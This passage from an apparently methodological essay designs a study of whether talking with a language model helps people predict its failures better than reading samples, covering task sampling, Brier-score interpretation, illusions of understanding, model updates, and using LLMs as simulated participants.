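Suppose the advantage of talking over reading averages 0.02 but varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.10. If everyone forecast the same 40 tasks, the choice of tasks alone would give the result a margin of error of about 0.03, larger than the effect. With 400 tasks, the margin would be about 0.01. Each participant should therefore forecast a random selection of tasks from a pool of at least 400, and the analysis should treat both people and tasks as samples from larger populations. Otherwise, the result would apply only to the tasks the researchers chose.

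### What the results would mean

A better Brier score doesn't by itself show that people learned where the model fails. Someone who raises their predicted chance of failure from 10% to 30% on every task improves their score from 0.25 to 0.21 but still can't say which tasks are risky. They have either learned about how often the model fails or just become more cautious. If they became even more cautious and predicted 50% for every task, their score would return to 0.25. The table shows what to look for in people who talked with the model, compared with people who saw only the samples.

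| | Brier score | Discrimination | Average forecast of failure | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Better | Better | Close to the true rate | Higher or unchanged |
| Illusion | No better | No better | Often too low | Higher |
| Mere caution | Better or worse | No better | Higher | Unchanged or lower |

People might forecast better on tasks like the samples and worse on unfamiliar ones, as happened with some subjects when Stringham and colleagues taught people written error patterns. The researchers should report the two kinds of task separately, because an average could hide both effects.

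The interaction itself could also create an illusion of understanding. If so, people who talked with the model would rate their understanding higher than transcript readers would rate theirs, but would predict its failures no better. Research on persuasion gives some reason to expect this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, conversations with two models changed people's opinions 41% and 52% more than 200-word messages from the same models did. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* reports that conversation made people more certain of their views whether or not they changed them. But the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) finds mixed results in direct comparisons, including an experiment in which a six-turn chat changed attitudes no more than a single generic message.

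The writing step can also help test whether people overrated what the conversation taught them. They probably did if ratings in the conversation group fell more after writing than after copying, and if this difference was larger than in the other groups. A fall of the same size in every group would be little evidence about the effect of conversation.

Even if the test found no difference between the groups, conversation could still help slightly. With 142 people per group and enough tasks, the margin of error would be about 0.014, so a measured difference of zero would rule out an advantage of 0.02 but not one of 0.01.

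### When every conversation is different

Two people who talk with the same model will ask different things and get different answers. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues call this problem "human-entangled-in-the-loop", because a person's replies are part of the method the researchers are evaluating. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one feature of the conversation.

By randomly assigning who gets a chance to talk with a model, researchers can measure the average effect of that chance even though no two conversations are alike, just as a trial can measure the effect of tutoring without scripting the lessons. They can't tell from random assignment alone which conversations worked or why, but they could learn more by having several people read each transcript. A transcript that helped all its readers would probably contain something useful, while large differences between its readers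 would suggest that the reader matters more than the transcript.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose testing people's predictions about a model on new examples, such as whether it will answer correctly. They also suggest testing whether people can use what they learned to improve the model. Success would be a practical sign of understanding, but this test is less direct than prediction because, as they acknowledge, other methods can improve a model without anyone understanding it better.

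They point out that a model may not know its own weaknesses, for example that it handles long documents poorly. If people learned nothing from a conversation, the model might have had nothing useful to tell them, or it might have explained itself well and still not been understood. A follow-up experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving the model an accurate list of its error patterns before the conversation. If people then learned to predict its failures, the original problem was the model's lack of self-knowledge. If they still didn't, the conversation was a poor way to teach them.

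### When the model is replaced

The model that researchers test may be obsolete by the time they publish. A company may even update it during the experiment, so that later participants talk with a different model from the one whose failures they are predicting. Even if researchers record the model's answers to all the tasks beforehand, an update can still change the conversations. Researchers can avoid such updates by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping the same copy throughout.

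The failure rates and error patterns would be out of date once the model was replaced. The differences between the groups might hold for later models, particularly if talking helped because people asked about their own misunderstandings. If it helped because the model described one obvious weakness, the benefit might disappear when developers fixed that weakness. The researchers should therefore test at least two or three models from different developers and publish the tasks and software so that others can repeat the experiment on newer models.

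### Language models in place of participants

Simulating the participants with language models would make repeated experiments much cheaper. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested how well this works by having 14 models act as participants in adapted versions of five published studies. One study taught people about blood alcohol, and another tested whether explanations helped people use an AI's advice. The paper checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had.

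A correlation of 1 means that a model's order matched the human order, and −1 means that it was the reverse. Across the five studies, the average correlation was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. Newer models were not always better. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order exactly in two studies but had a correlation of −0.5 in a third, which tested whether explanations helped people improve a model.

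Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ranking of three conditions correlates positively with the human ranking half the time. More convincingly, eight of the 14 models matched the human order exactly in the blood alcohol study, where we would expect two or three to do so by chance. But the models were not independent of one another, so even this evidence is weaker than it appears. None of the five studies compared a conversation with a written explanation.

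Kenny and colleagues explain that a ranking should hold even if the scores are wrong, provided that the errors differ by less than the true scores do. Suppose that people scored 0.19 after talking and 0.21 after reading, where lower is better. If language models standing in for them scored 0.05 better in both groups, they would get 0.14 after talking and 0.16 after reading, and talking would still look better. If the models scored 0.02 better after talking but 0.05 better after reading, they would get 0.17 and 0.16, and reading would look better.

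This is a serious risk for the proposed experiment because the expected difference is small. In Hong and Roth's study, language models disagreed with people about individual predictions. Kenny and colleagues found that language models did some tasks so well without help that explanations could barely improve their scores. Similarly, a language model might predict another model's failures without help because it makes the same mistakes.

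*INTERACT* (2024) tried a version of the transcript comparison with language models as students. A small Llama model read conversations between a larger Llama model and a teacher instead of having its own. Its score fell by 2.9 points on academic papers and rose by 2.9 on film plots, so reading better questions gave no clear advantage. But people may get bored with someone else's questions or realize they should have asked them, and an experiment on language models can't show how often either happens.

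Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to complement user studies, not replace them. In this experiment, language models could help the researchers find confusing instructions, discard tasks that are too easy to forecast and choose between drafts of the written explanation. The main comparison still needs people, because a language model's rating of its own understanding doesn't show whether a conversation would leave a person overconfident.
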